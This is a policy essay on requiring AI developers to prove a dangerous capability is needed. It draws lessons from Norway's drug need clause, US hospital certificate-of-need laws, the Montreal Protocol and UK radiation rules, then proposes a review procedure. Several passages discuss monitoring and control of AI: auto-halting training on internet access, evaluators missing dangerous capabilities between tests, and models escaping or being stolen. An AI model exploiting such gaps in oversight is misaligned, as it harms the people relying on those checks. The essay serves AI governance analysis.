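Laws that demand proof of need have worked best when the thing they restrict does some harm and reviewers can compare it with a known alternative. Norway used such a law to keep unnecessary medicines off its market for half a century, and governments used another to decide who could keep using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American states that make hospitals prove need before expanding have had much worse results. Their laws have reduced the number of hospitals without clearly lowering costs, and let existing hospitals obstruct new ones.

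### Norway's need clause

From 1941 until the start of 1994, a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in Norway had to show that the country needed it. Parliament had added this requirement to a law that already required medicines to be "medically justified". The law never defined "need", but Hobæk and Lie (2019) explain in *Less Is More* that a new drug had to meet a need that existing drugs did not, or meet a need better than they did, for example at a lower price.

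For decades the director of health, Karl Evang, decided each case in monthly meetings with a council of doctors and pharmacists. From 1964 he shared this power with the other members of a small board. Reviewers considered need first, and if they found none, they did not evaluate the drug further.

Norway rejected about 40% of drug applications between 1981 and 1983, according to *Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016). Lack of need played a part in 60% of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all applications. Norway had about 2,200 drug products on its market, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000.

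The reviewers were especially strict with antibiotics, because unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant. By 1971 they had approved three cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that companies were rapidly expanding, and by 1979 they had rejected at least ten more. A company had to show that in some situation doctors would choose its drug over every other antibiotic on sale, and the reviewers often thought penicillin was the better choice.

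A necessity test can also settle a case when people cannot agree on the risk. Some doctors suspected that hormone pregnancy tests, which women took as a drug, caused birth defects, but experts disagreed about the evidence. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, Norway and several other countries withdrew these drugs earlier than others because a non-invasive test was available, so patients would lose nothing. A reviewer who cannot determine how much risk an AI model adds could likewise refuse it if a safer tool would do the job.

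Patients could still get a drug that Norway had refused if their doctor applied for a special licence, which the authorities rarely denied. They granted 16,000 licences in 1977, and in some large hospitals these drugs accounted for up to a fifth of spending on medicines. Norway could be strict partly because other countries kept approving and producing the drugs it refused.

The clause kept the number of drugs down, but its other effects are harder to establish. For example, Norway never approved benoxaprofen, which other countries withdrew after it harmed patients, and the country has had relatively little antibiotic resistance. Evaluations found that the clause did not significantly delay important new drugs, and may have sped up their approval by sparing reviewers work on other drugs. But Norwegians' total consumption of medicines rose while the clause was in force, and spending on medicines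 stayed low after it ended.

Norway gave up the clause to join the European single market, where regulators could judge a new medicine only on its quality, safety and efficacy. People whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed said the government traded it away, partly to protect the state monopoly on alcohol sales. The director of health at the time objected publicly, but he had few allies. The reviewers had worked in private and never published their criteria, and many doctors did not know that Norway was about to drop the clause.

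Analysts expected Norway's drug market to grow to between 3,000 and 4,000 products within a few years. It grew more gradually, although Norway did approve more drugs that closely resembled existing ones. Hospitals and the public insurance system took over some of the screening by choosing which drugs to buy or pay for. One interviewee most regretted the loss of the five-year limit on approvals, which had forced companies to show that people still needed their drugs.

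### Hospitals and the competitor's veto

In most American states, a hospital must obtain a certificate of need before it adds beds, buys certain equipment or opens certain services. The tests vary, but applicants must generally "first prove to regulators that the facility or service is needed" (Slivinski and Mitchell, *Certificate of Need*, 2026). According to Becker's ASC's *CON laws are backfiring*, 39 states require a certificate for at least one service or technology.

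These laws were a response to rising costs. When New York introduced the first one in 1964, insurers generally paid hospitals according to what they spent, so hospitals had little reason not to build more beds than they needed and find patients to fill them. In 1975, Congress threatened to withhold federal money from states without a certificate programme, and within four years all but three states had one. By 1986, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, had started paying a fixed amount for each diagnosis, which removed much of the incentive to overbuild. Congress dropped the requirement that year, but most states kept their laws.

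State health planning agencies decide applications, but competitors can often intervene in them. *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2025) found that only 6 of the 38 states with such controls prevent outsiders from doing so. An existing hospital can argue at a public hearing that its town does not need another one, which critics call the "competitor's veto".

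In Kentucky, opposition seems to make applications slower and more likely to fail. Among applications that went through a formal review between 2019 and 2023, officials denied 57% of opposed applications and 16% of unopposed ones. Opposed applications took 10.2 months on average, compared with 5.4 for the others. Competitors presumably choose which applications to fight, so their opposition may explain only part of the difference.

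Denial rates can also understate these laws' effect. West Virginia denied only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because competitors opposed them. Some hospitals probably never apply, since preparing an application is expensive. In North Carolina, one consulting firm charged at least $27,000 for help with an application and a hearing, and an appeal could cost up to $300,000.

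Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude from several decades of research that the laws reduce the number of hospitals and specialised surgery centres. The effects on prices are mixed. For procedures that only hospitals perform, most studies find that the laws either don't affect quality or worsen it, though Courtemanche and Garuccio found more favourable results for services also available outside hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals in states with these laws were more likely to have most of their beds full.

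It is less clear that established hospitals profit from the laws, and the evidence is mixed. The same rules restrict their own expansion, and existing providers submitted 76% of the Kentucky applications. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded this review, so its finding that hospitals do not clearly benefit deserves some caution. In a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Slivinski and Mitchell reviewed nearly 130 studies and argue that the laws harm patients by reducing the supply of care. The two reviews disagree more about who benefits from the laws than about how the laws affect patients.

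### Essential uses of banned chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer but allows narrow exceptions. UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which the treaty's member countries adopted in 1992, sets two conditions for an "essential" use. The use must be "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", and there must be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

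Even when a use meets both conditions, the country must also have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and any emissions, and nobody may produce more of the chemical if existing or recycled stocks are sufficient.

A government that wants an exemption has to nominate the use months before the member countries' annual meeting. A technical panel then recommends how much of the chemical to allow, for how long, and how to speed up the switch to an alternative. The countries make the final decision, and the panel reconsiders uses that have already qualified in its later reports. For example, asthma inhalers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel the medicine, and that use could remain essential only until there was a feasible replacement.

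Because exemptions are limited in this way, whether they eventually end matters more than what share of nominations countries refuse. Ending them can take a long time. The agenda in UNEP's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 2013, about two decades after the test began, countries were still deciding on essential uses for the following year, including a CFC for the Russian aerospace industry.

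The treaty's members made the process easier for laboratories. According to C2ES (2016), an American climate policy organisation, they exempted small laboratory uses as a group, so nobody had to apply for each one. They then removed particular uses from the exemption as acceptable alternatives appeared. This avoided a great deal of paperwork, but the members had to notice when a use was no longer necessary.

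The treaty has ended nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered. This was mostly due to the bans, and it is hard to say how much the test of need contributed. The test probably made the bans easier to accept, since no country had to take away patients' inhalers before a replacement existed.

### Judging radiation by the class

British law forbids any new kind of activity that exposes people to ionising radiation until the government finds it justified. According to the UK government's guide to the rules, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), an activity is justified if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health. The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. A justified activity still needs separate safety approvals, so a reactor developer must show that the design is justified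 and, through other processes, that each power station is safe.

The government decides on whole classes of activity. If it finds a reactor design justified, nobody has to justify each new power station that uses it. This works when everything in the class has broadly similar benefits and harms. Under the guide, industrial radiography, which uses radiation to inspect objects, is one broad class, but different reactor designs may need separate decisions.

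Applicants must supply the evidence, but they don't have to compare their activity with alternatives, so the rule tests proportionality but not necessity. Better alternatives can matter later, because anyone may ask the government to review an existing class if important new evidence appears about other ways to achieve the same aim.

The minister who decides must be separate from anyone who promotes or uses the activity. The energy department approved two reactor designs in 2010, but since 2020 the environment secretary has made these decisions for nuclear power.

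Refusals are rare. The UK government's *Decisions determined before JoPIIRR came to force in 2004* lists nine approvals and one refusal, for radioactive attachments to lightning conductors. A later UK government list, running to 2024, lists four approvals and one refusal, for a radioactive source to measure gas flow in smart meters. Lightning conductors and gas meters both work without radioactive material, so the reviewers may have considered alternatives even though applicants didn't have to.

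Applicants withdrew seven of the 26 entries on the later list. Another 11 ended with a ruling on whether the activity was new, because activities already under way in Britain do not need approval. In 2010, for instance, the government told two companies that scanning vehicles with people inside was new. The list shows no full application from either company afterwards. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013), which it still updates, records that the Home Office applied in December 2025 to X-ray lorry cabs with the driver inside.

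The most recent approval shows how the process can become a formality. In March 2026, the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* approved a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce, 20 months after the application. The final regulations, the UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026), followed in July. The reactor is cooled by ordinary water, as were all three designs the government had already approved through this process. The government's commissioned review, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), called the process "duplicative" for such reactors and proposed abolishing it for them.

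The government agreed with the aim. Truman and McCormack report in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* that it plans a single application to cover all reactors of this kind. That seems sensible, since asking the same question about a fifth similar reactor would probably reveal little, but a reactor that used a different fuel or coolant would raise new questions.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

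The hospital laws are the strongest evidence against requiring proof of need, but the harm from an unnecessary hospital ward is wasted money. An unnecessary antibiotic helps bacteria become resistant, and an unnecessary tonne of CFCs damages the ozone layer, so refusing them does some good even if the reviewer has slightly misjudged the need. A model that writes exploits is more like the antibiotic than the ward, because thieves can steal it and it can do harm during testing.

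Reviewers also need to know what they are reviewing. The ozone treaty lists the chemicals it covers, and a CFC was the same substance in 2013 as in 1992. AI capabilities are much less stable. The term "exploit-writing" would cover both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was far better at it. An AI rule would need a short list of capabilities with a measured level for each, and somebody would have to revise the levels often. Otherwise reviewers could spend much of their time deciding what counts as new, as the British government has done with radiation.

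Reviewers should be able to check alternatives when a developer deliberately trains for a capability. Norway's reviewers could compare a cephalosporin with penicillin, and an AI reviewer could test whether an existing model is good enough for the specialists who examine old hospital scanners. This is much harder when the capability is a by-product of general training, because the reviewer would have to forecast demand for a whole product, much as American health planners do.

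Proof of need could easily protect the biggest AI companies. Suppose a small developer wants to build a model for the scanner specialists, and OpenAI already sells one that works. The newcomer would fail a strict necessity test because OpenAI's model is an existing alternative. OpenAI could then raise its prices or stop serving small hospitals. The cost of applying would also be a bigger burden for the newcomer, and a rule that exempted existing models, as Britain exempts existing uses of radiation, would add to OpenAI's advantage.

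When Norway required proof of need for new drugs, it usually allowed several brands of the same drug, and treated a cheaper version as needed. Someone reviewing an AI capability could likewise accept that hospitals need a second supplier if the first is expensive, unreliable or unwilling to serve them. This would add a risk that Norway did not face, because each new developer holds another set of model weights that someone could steal. The reviewer should consider that risk, but not the profits that the existing supplier would lose.

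Rival developers will know more than almost anyone about whether a claim of need is true, so the reviewer should use what they know. They could submit test results in writing for the reviewer to check independently, but they should not be able to force a hearing or delay a decision. Norway's board took a similar precaution in 1965, when it stopped its members from meeting drug companies in person and accepted only written information. An AI rule could fairly easily limit competitors' role in this way, whoever makes the decisions.

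Approving a class of models instead of a single company's model would help newcomers too. A reviewer might find a need for models that can exploit flaws in certain hospital scanners, up to a stated level of skill. Any developer could then build one if its safety case was good enough. The British government can consider whether many reactors would change the balance of benefit and harm, and an AI reviewer would have to ask the same about many copies of a dangerous model. Approval should also expire, as Norway's did. Five years would be far too long for AI, but a year might be reasonable.

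Deciding what should happen when the evidence is missing is harder. All four systems forbid the activity until the applicant makes its case, so this default does not explain why some worked better than others. They differ in how easily people can get around a wrong refusal. A Norwegian doctor could obtain a special licence, and a British doctor can use a radiation procedure outside the approved classes if a patient needs it. But a hospital that was not allowed to build a ward cannot make an exception for a patient who needs one.

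Refusing to let a developer train a model is more like refusing the ward than refusing a drug, because a hospital cannot use a special licence to get a model that does not exist. The hospital might be able to use a foreign model, as Norwegian patients used foreign drugs. But criminals could also use a foreign model to attack hospitals anywhere, whereas a drug that Norway refused did little harm there if it stayed abroad.

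Refusal can still be the right default for the most dangerous capabilities, but the reviewer has to work quickly and let developers return with new evidence. The Rolls-Royce reactor will presumably be just as useful after a 20-month review, but a model that gives defenders a six-month head start would be worth very little by then.

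## Who would decide, and with what power

Most of the people who can see an AI developer's plans before training starts work for the developer or were invited by it. Regulators with legal power usually see the model only after training. Someone reviewing whether a dangerous capability is needed would have to see the plans before training and have the power to refuse them. The most likely candidate is a small licensing agency that relies on assessors inside the companies and on government testers. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such an agency.

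The American review of pathogen research relies mainly on control of public funding, so governments can't simply copy it for AI. A virologist who loses a federal grant often has to give up the experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants to review AI capabilities needs another way to enforce its decisions.

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast it can act | Who might capture it |
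|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own committee | Plans, reward code and test results | Any run or release | Within hours | Executives and investors |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Nothing directly | Days or weeks, if already on site | The company that lets it in |
| Government testing institute | Usually a finished or nearly finished model | Nothing, unless a law says so | Days or weeks | Developers who control access, and ministers |
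| Licensing agency | Whatever the law makes developers hand over | Training, release or both | Weeks to years | Large developers and politicians |
| Buyer or funder | What the seller tells it | Its own payments | As fast as it can negotiate | Its own interest in the product |

### Reviewers inside the company

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The controls OpenAI describes for these stages all concern safety. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job also halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

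A model trained to attack old hospital scanners could pass every one of these reviews without anyone explaining why hospitals need it. Requiring that explanation would add little work. OpenAI already lists market analyses and consultation with outside experts among the sources for its risk assessments, and it could use the same sources to help determine whether hospitals have an alternative.

Getting an honest answer is harder, because a refusal costs the company money. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Companies do sometimes accept such costs. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training too, but outsiders learned of the delay only when the chief executive wrote about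 it.

A committee can have more formal independence than this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, says the company's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board and owes a duty only to the nonprofit's mission. The committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a model's release, and directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. That removes one motive for approving a dangerous model. However, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a developer could describe almost any capability as serving it.

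Outside auditors have recently gained much closer access to AI developers' work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on its premises. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, after committing to give them "employee-like access".

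An assessor with that kind of access could read the list of reinforcement learning tasks before a run and notice one that rewards the model for producing working exploits. At present it would have no reason to ask what the exploits were for, and no power to stop the run if the answer was poor. It could publish its concerns or leave. Both are serious threats to a company that wants to look responsible, but the company may not invite back an assessor that uses them.

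The White House has endorsed a similar arrangement for the whole industry. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an accord with four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. All four layers concern whether the controls work, and all are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took self-policing to be one of the main terms of the deal.

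### A government tester or a licensing agency

Government testing institutes have no product to sell, and some have considerable skill. Britain's AI Security Institute showed with its Zero Energy network that it could measure a dangerous capability more convincingly than most outsiders. Its staff could also provide evidence about need by running existing models on the hospital scanners and reporting whether the models fail.

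*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs if developers are to report to it: information security, technical competence, independence, and governance capacity, which includes legal authority. The British institute has strong technical competence, but its early access to models began with voluntary commitments by developers, and a body that can test models only with developers' consent has no power to block a training run.

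A licensing agency could make the decision. The most detailed recent proposal for a similar system comes from Anthropic, a company it would regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing before release. Qualified third parties would test each model for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter deployment if it judged the risk unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

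In November Amodei outlined five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. The last two apply to development, whereas the June proposal was mostly about deployment. Neither the principles nor the June proposal would require developers to show that a capability is needed. Under the June proposal, testers would measure how dangerous the scanner model was, and officials would decide whether that danger was acceptable, possibly without hearing from a hospital.

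The threshold for coverage would also be wrong for this purpose. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and meet a size test, such as generating over $500 million from AI. A small firm that trained an open-weight model further on exploits would probably not be covered. A rule requiring developers to justify need would have to depend on the capability as well as the developer's size.

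Amodei leaves room for a stricter approach. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. A licence to hold nuclear material normally states what the material is for, so if that comparison became accurate, asking developers what a dangerous capability is for would seem ordinary.

Companies could capture an agency that has the power to refuse them permission to build something. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance, a danger familiar from the American hospital laws. Politicians could capture the agency too. A president who thought companies should police themselves could appoint reviewers who approved everything, and one with a grudge against a company could have its applications refused. Amodei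 wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Fixed terms for reviewers, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, though none would fully protect the agency from a determined government.

### Buyers and funders

A buyer can withhold only its own payments, but it is the reviewer most likely to ask about need without being legally required to. A hospital group that pays for security testing wants to know what the exploit-writing model can do that its current tools can't. When Norway dropped its need clause, hospitals and the public insurance system similarly took over part of the screening.

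Most customers see a model only after the developer has trained it, so the model still exists if one hospital group declines to buy it. A customer that pays for development in advance has more influence. A health ministry that agreed to fund the scanner model, for example, could make its first payment depend on a comparison with existing models, and a later one on the finished model staying below an agreed level of skill. The ministry would have the same kind of power as the pathogen system, on a smaller scale, but only while its money mattered to the developer.

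Investors and suppliers could also set conditions. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, could in principle refuse to sell chips to a developer that will not explain its plans. But investors and chip sellers profit when developers build more, so they are poorly placed to judge whether a model is unnecessary.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This sounds closer to a test of need because it limits capability itself. A lab could pass each threshold only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

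The measure they favour is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. If the model gave the correct fragments probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then

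perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity measures a model's general ability and doesn't separately measure its skill at hacking or virology. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they write exploits, depending on what their developers rewarded in later training. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still train its model to hack.

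In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for disease and defence against cyber threats as reasons for building more capable AI. These are reasons for building AI in general. A lab would not have to connect any of them to the next threshold, only show that its safeguards were good enough.

Constantin points out that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to "no limits". That seems too harsh, since a lab that could no longer monitor its model would have to stop. But a limit that moves whenever safeguards improve would never stop a lab from developing a useless capability, as long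 as the capability was well contained.

### Halting when assumptions cannot be justified

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would put a heavier burden on developers. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they point out that a safety test proves little unless certain assumptions hold, and they identify three for existing models. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, used test tasks that are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and drawn out the model's full ability.

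The second assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose the scanner developer tests whether its model can break into a simplified scanner, and treats failure as evidence that the model could not break into a real one. The inference works only if any model that can break into the real scanner can also break into the simplified one. If the real scanner has a network connection that the simplified one lacks, a model might fail the test and still be able to break into the real scanner.

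Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions. For example, developers often plan to stop when a model shows a weaker ability that they expect to come before the dangerous one. This assumes that the weaker ability comes first, and that enough training separates the two for a test to fall in between. If the dangerous ability appears after only two more days of training, a weekly test can miss the interval. Barnett and Thiergart say no method exists to predict the size of this gap, or whether there is one.

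Under one proposal, developers would publish their assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Regulators could halt development if tests showed unacceptable danger or if the experts found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

The two authors think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI that acts on its own, so a strict version of the rule might immediately stop much frontier training. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the rule. The authors would presumably answer that nobody should call a model safe based on a test that nobody can justify relying on.

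The rule is about safety, so a developer could satisfy it without a good reason for wanting the model. But the method would also suit claims of need. The scanner developer's claim assumes that existing models fail on this equipment, that hospitals will disconnect the scanners the specialists identify, and that the manufacturer has stopped issuing repairs. The developer could list these assumptions with evidence for each, and an outside expert could check most of them with a few phone calls.

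*Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, comes closest to a justification requirement in its timing. It calls for policymakers to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all, and to require safety guarantees before developers build the others. One reason it gives is that developers may create dangerous models on purpose to improve their safety methods, much as virologists do in gain-of-function research, and thieves could then steal the models. But none of these proposals, including this one, would make a developer show that a less dangerous model could not do the job.

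### Secrecy, speed and relocation

A filing that explains what a developer plans to train, and why, would be valuable to its rivals. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sharing different information with different groups. Only government would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the reward functions, which are the rules for scoring a model's attempts. Findings about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. They admit that the two kinds of information overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a trade secret.

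An agency that collected every developer's plans would also become an attractive target for spies. It would be safer for reviewers to read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions. OpenAI's secure site for its assessors shows that a willing company can arrange this.

Reviewers will usually know less than the developer. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Their lack of information is a serious handicap in judging safety, but the developer's advantage is smaller in judging need, because much of the evidence lies outside the company. A hospital technician knows more than an AI engineer about which scanners are still in use and whether anyone can disconnect them, and the agency can ask the technician directly.

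Companies will learn to write boilerplate justifications, such as "Defenders need advanced capabilities to keep pace with evolving threats," that would fit any model from any developer. The agency should send back any justification that another company could file word for word, and the deadline for a decision should not start until a proper one arrives. A year after approving a filing, the agency should also compare it with what customers did with the model. If the benefits a developer predicted in its last three filings did not appear, the agency should hold the fourth to a higher standard.

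Publishing the justification could help attackers. If it showed that no existing tool can protect a certain make of scanner, criminals would know which scanner to attack. Barnett and Thiergart want public scrutiny only where publication is safe, and warn against alerting malicious actors to new threats. The agency could publish its decision, the general purpose and the limits it set, but withhold product names and test results until hospitals had repaired or disconnected the machines. Because the agency might use this secrecy to hide a weak decision, a legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance could read the full file.

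The objection that review would be too slow is partly right. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in the United States and Europe, in part because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An AI agency that worked at a similar pace would in effect refuse everything. But the agency could start before a model is finished, whereas a drug regulator waits for trial results. It could review the planned reinforcement learning tasks during pretraining, which takes weeks or months for a large model. OpenAI already wants developers to produce safety documents before they continue a frontier reinforcement learning run, so developers could file their justification of need at the same point.

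The hardest problem is that developers could move abroad. A country can apply the duty to sales as well as training, so that a developer that leaves still needs approval before it serves customers there. The EU's AI Act already covers companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Moving is also harder for a developer that depends on enormous data centres and restricted chips than for one that needs only office space. For the largest companies, access to American and European customers is probably worth more than avoiding a month's review.

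None of this stops a foreign developer that does not want those customers. Its model could still escape, or criminals could steal it and use it against hospitals anywhere. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that countries collaborate on AI development to reduce the pressure to race. Until such cooperation exists, a national rule would reduce the number of dangerous models but could not control all of them. It would be most useful for capabilities that only a few companies in a few countries can build.

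### From filing to renewed review

A workable procedure would give each reviewer the part of the review it does best. The time limits here are illustrative, but short enough for the review to run during pretraining.

1. The company's own committee checks whether the training plan includes a listed capability, either as a goal or as a result that a competent developer should foresee. A named executive signs the answer, and the agency audits a sample of the negative ones.
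2. If the plan does include one, the developer files its purpose, the tasks it will reward, a ceiling for the capability, the alternatives it tested, the expected benefit and harm, and the intended users. It files its safety case separately.
3. Within five working days, the agency accepts the filing or returns it as incomplete. If an existing approval already covers this class of model, the developer needs only to show that it meets the conditions.
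4. Assessors inside the company compare the filing with the actual reward code. The government testing institute tries the most promising alternatives.
5. Within 30 days of accepting the filing, the agency approves the plan, approves part of it, or refuses. It gives written reasons, and an approval lasts for one year.

In the scanner case, the institute might find that an existing model can break into two of the five types of scanner. The agency would then approve training for the other three. It would limit the model's skill against anything else and list the kinds of specialist who may use it. The developer would still need an accepted safety case before it started training.

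Somebody should argue against each application, because the developer will have a team arguing for it and the patients who bear the risk will usually not know about it. OpenAI's guidelines provide for a dissenting report from another team. The agency could give the same job to one of its staff, who could also appeal against an approval. Rival developers could submit test results but not appeal.

The developer would have 14 days to appeal against a refusal, and a panel that took no part in the first decision would rule within another 21 days. In the meantime, the developer could not train on the disputed tasks but could continue with everything else. The panel would consider only whether the agency had made a mistake on the evidence it had. A developer with new evidence, such as a failed trial of the alternative, would file again and get a faster answer, because most of the work would already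 be done. After the panel's ruling, either side could go to court on a point of law.

When the agency misses its own deadline, as it sometimes will, the case should go straight to the appeal panel, which would have ten days to decide. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let a government defeat the system by understaffing the agency, while treating it as refusal would let officials kill a project by ignoring it, much as the tuberculosis researchers were left waiting for a review body that had not appeared. For real emergencies, such as criminals already attacking the scanners, the agency could give a provisional answer in three days and limit any approval to the models and users needed to respond to that attack.

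The agency would review a model again if its purpose changed. Suppose the scanner developer later wants to sell its model to companies that test car software. The agency would ask whether these companies need the model, whether they have a safer alternative, and how much the extra accounts and copies would add to the risk. It would not have to ask again whether anyone should build the model, since it already exists. This review might take ten days. The developer would need to submit a full filing to train the model further to attack car software. It would also need to submit one to publish the weights, because nobody could then hold users to any purpose.
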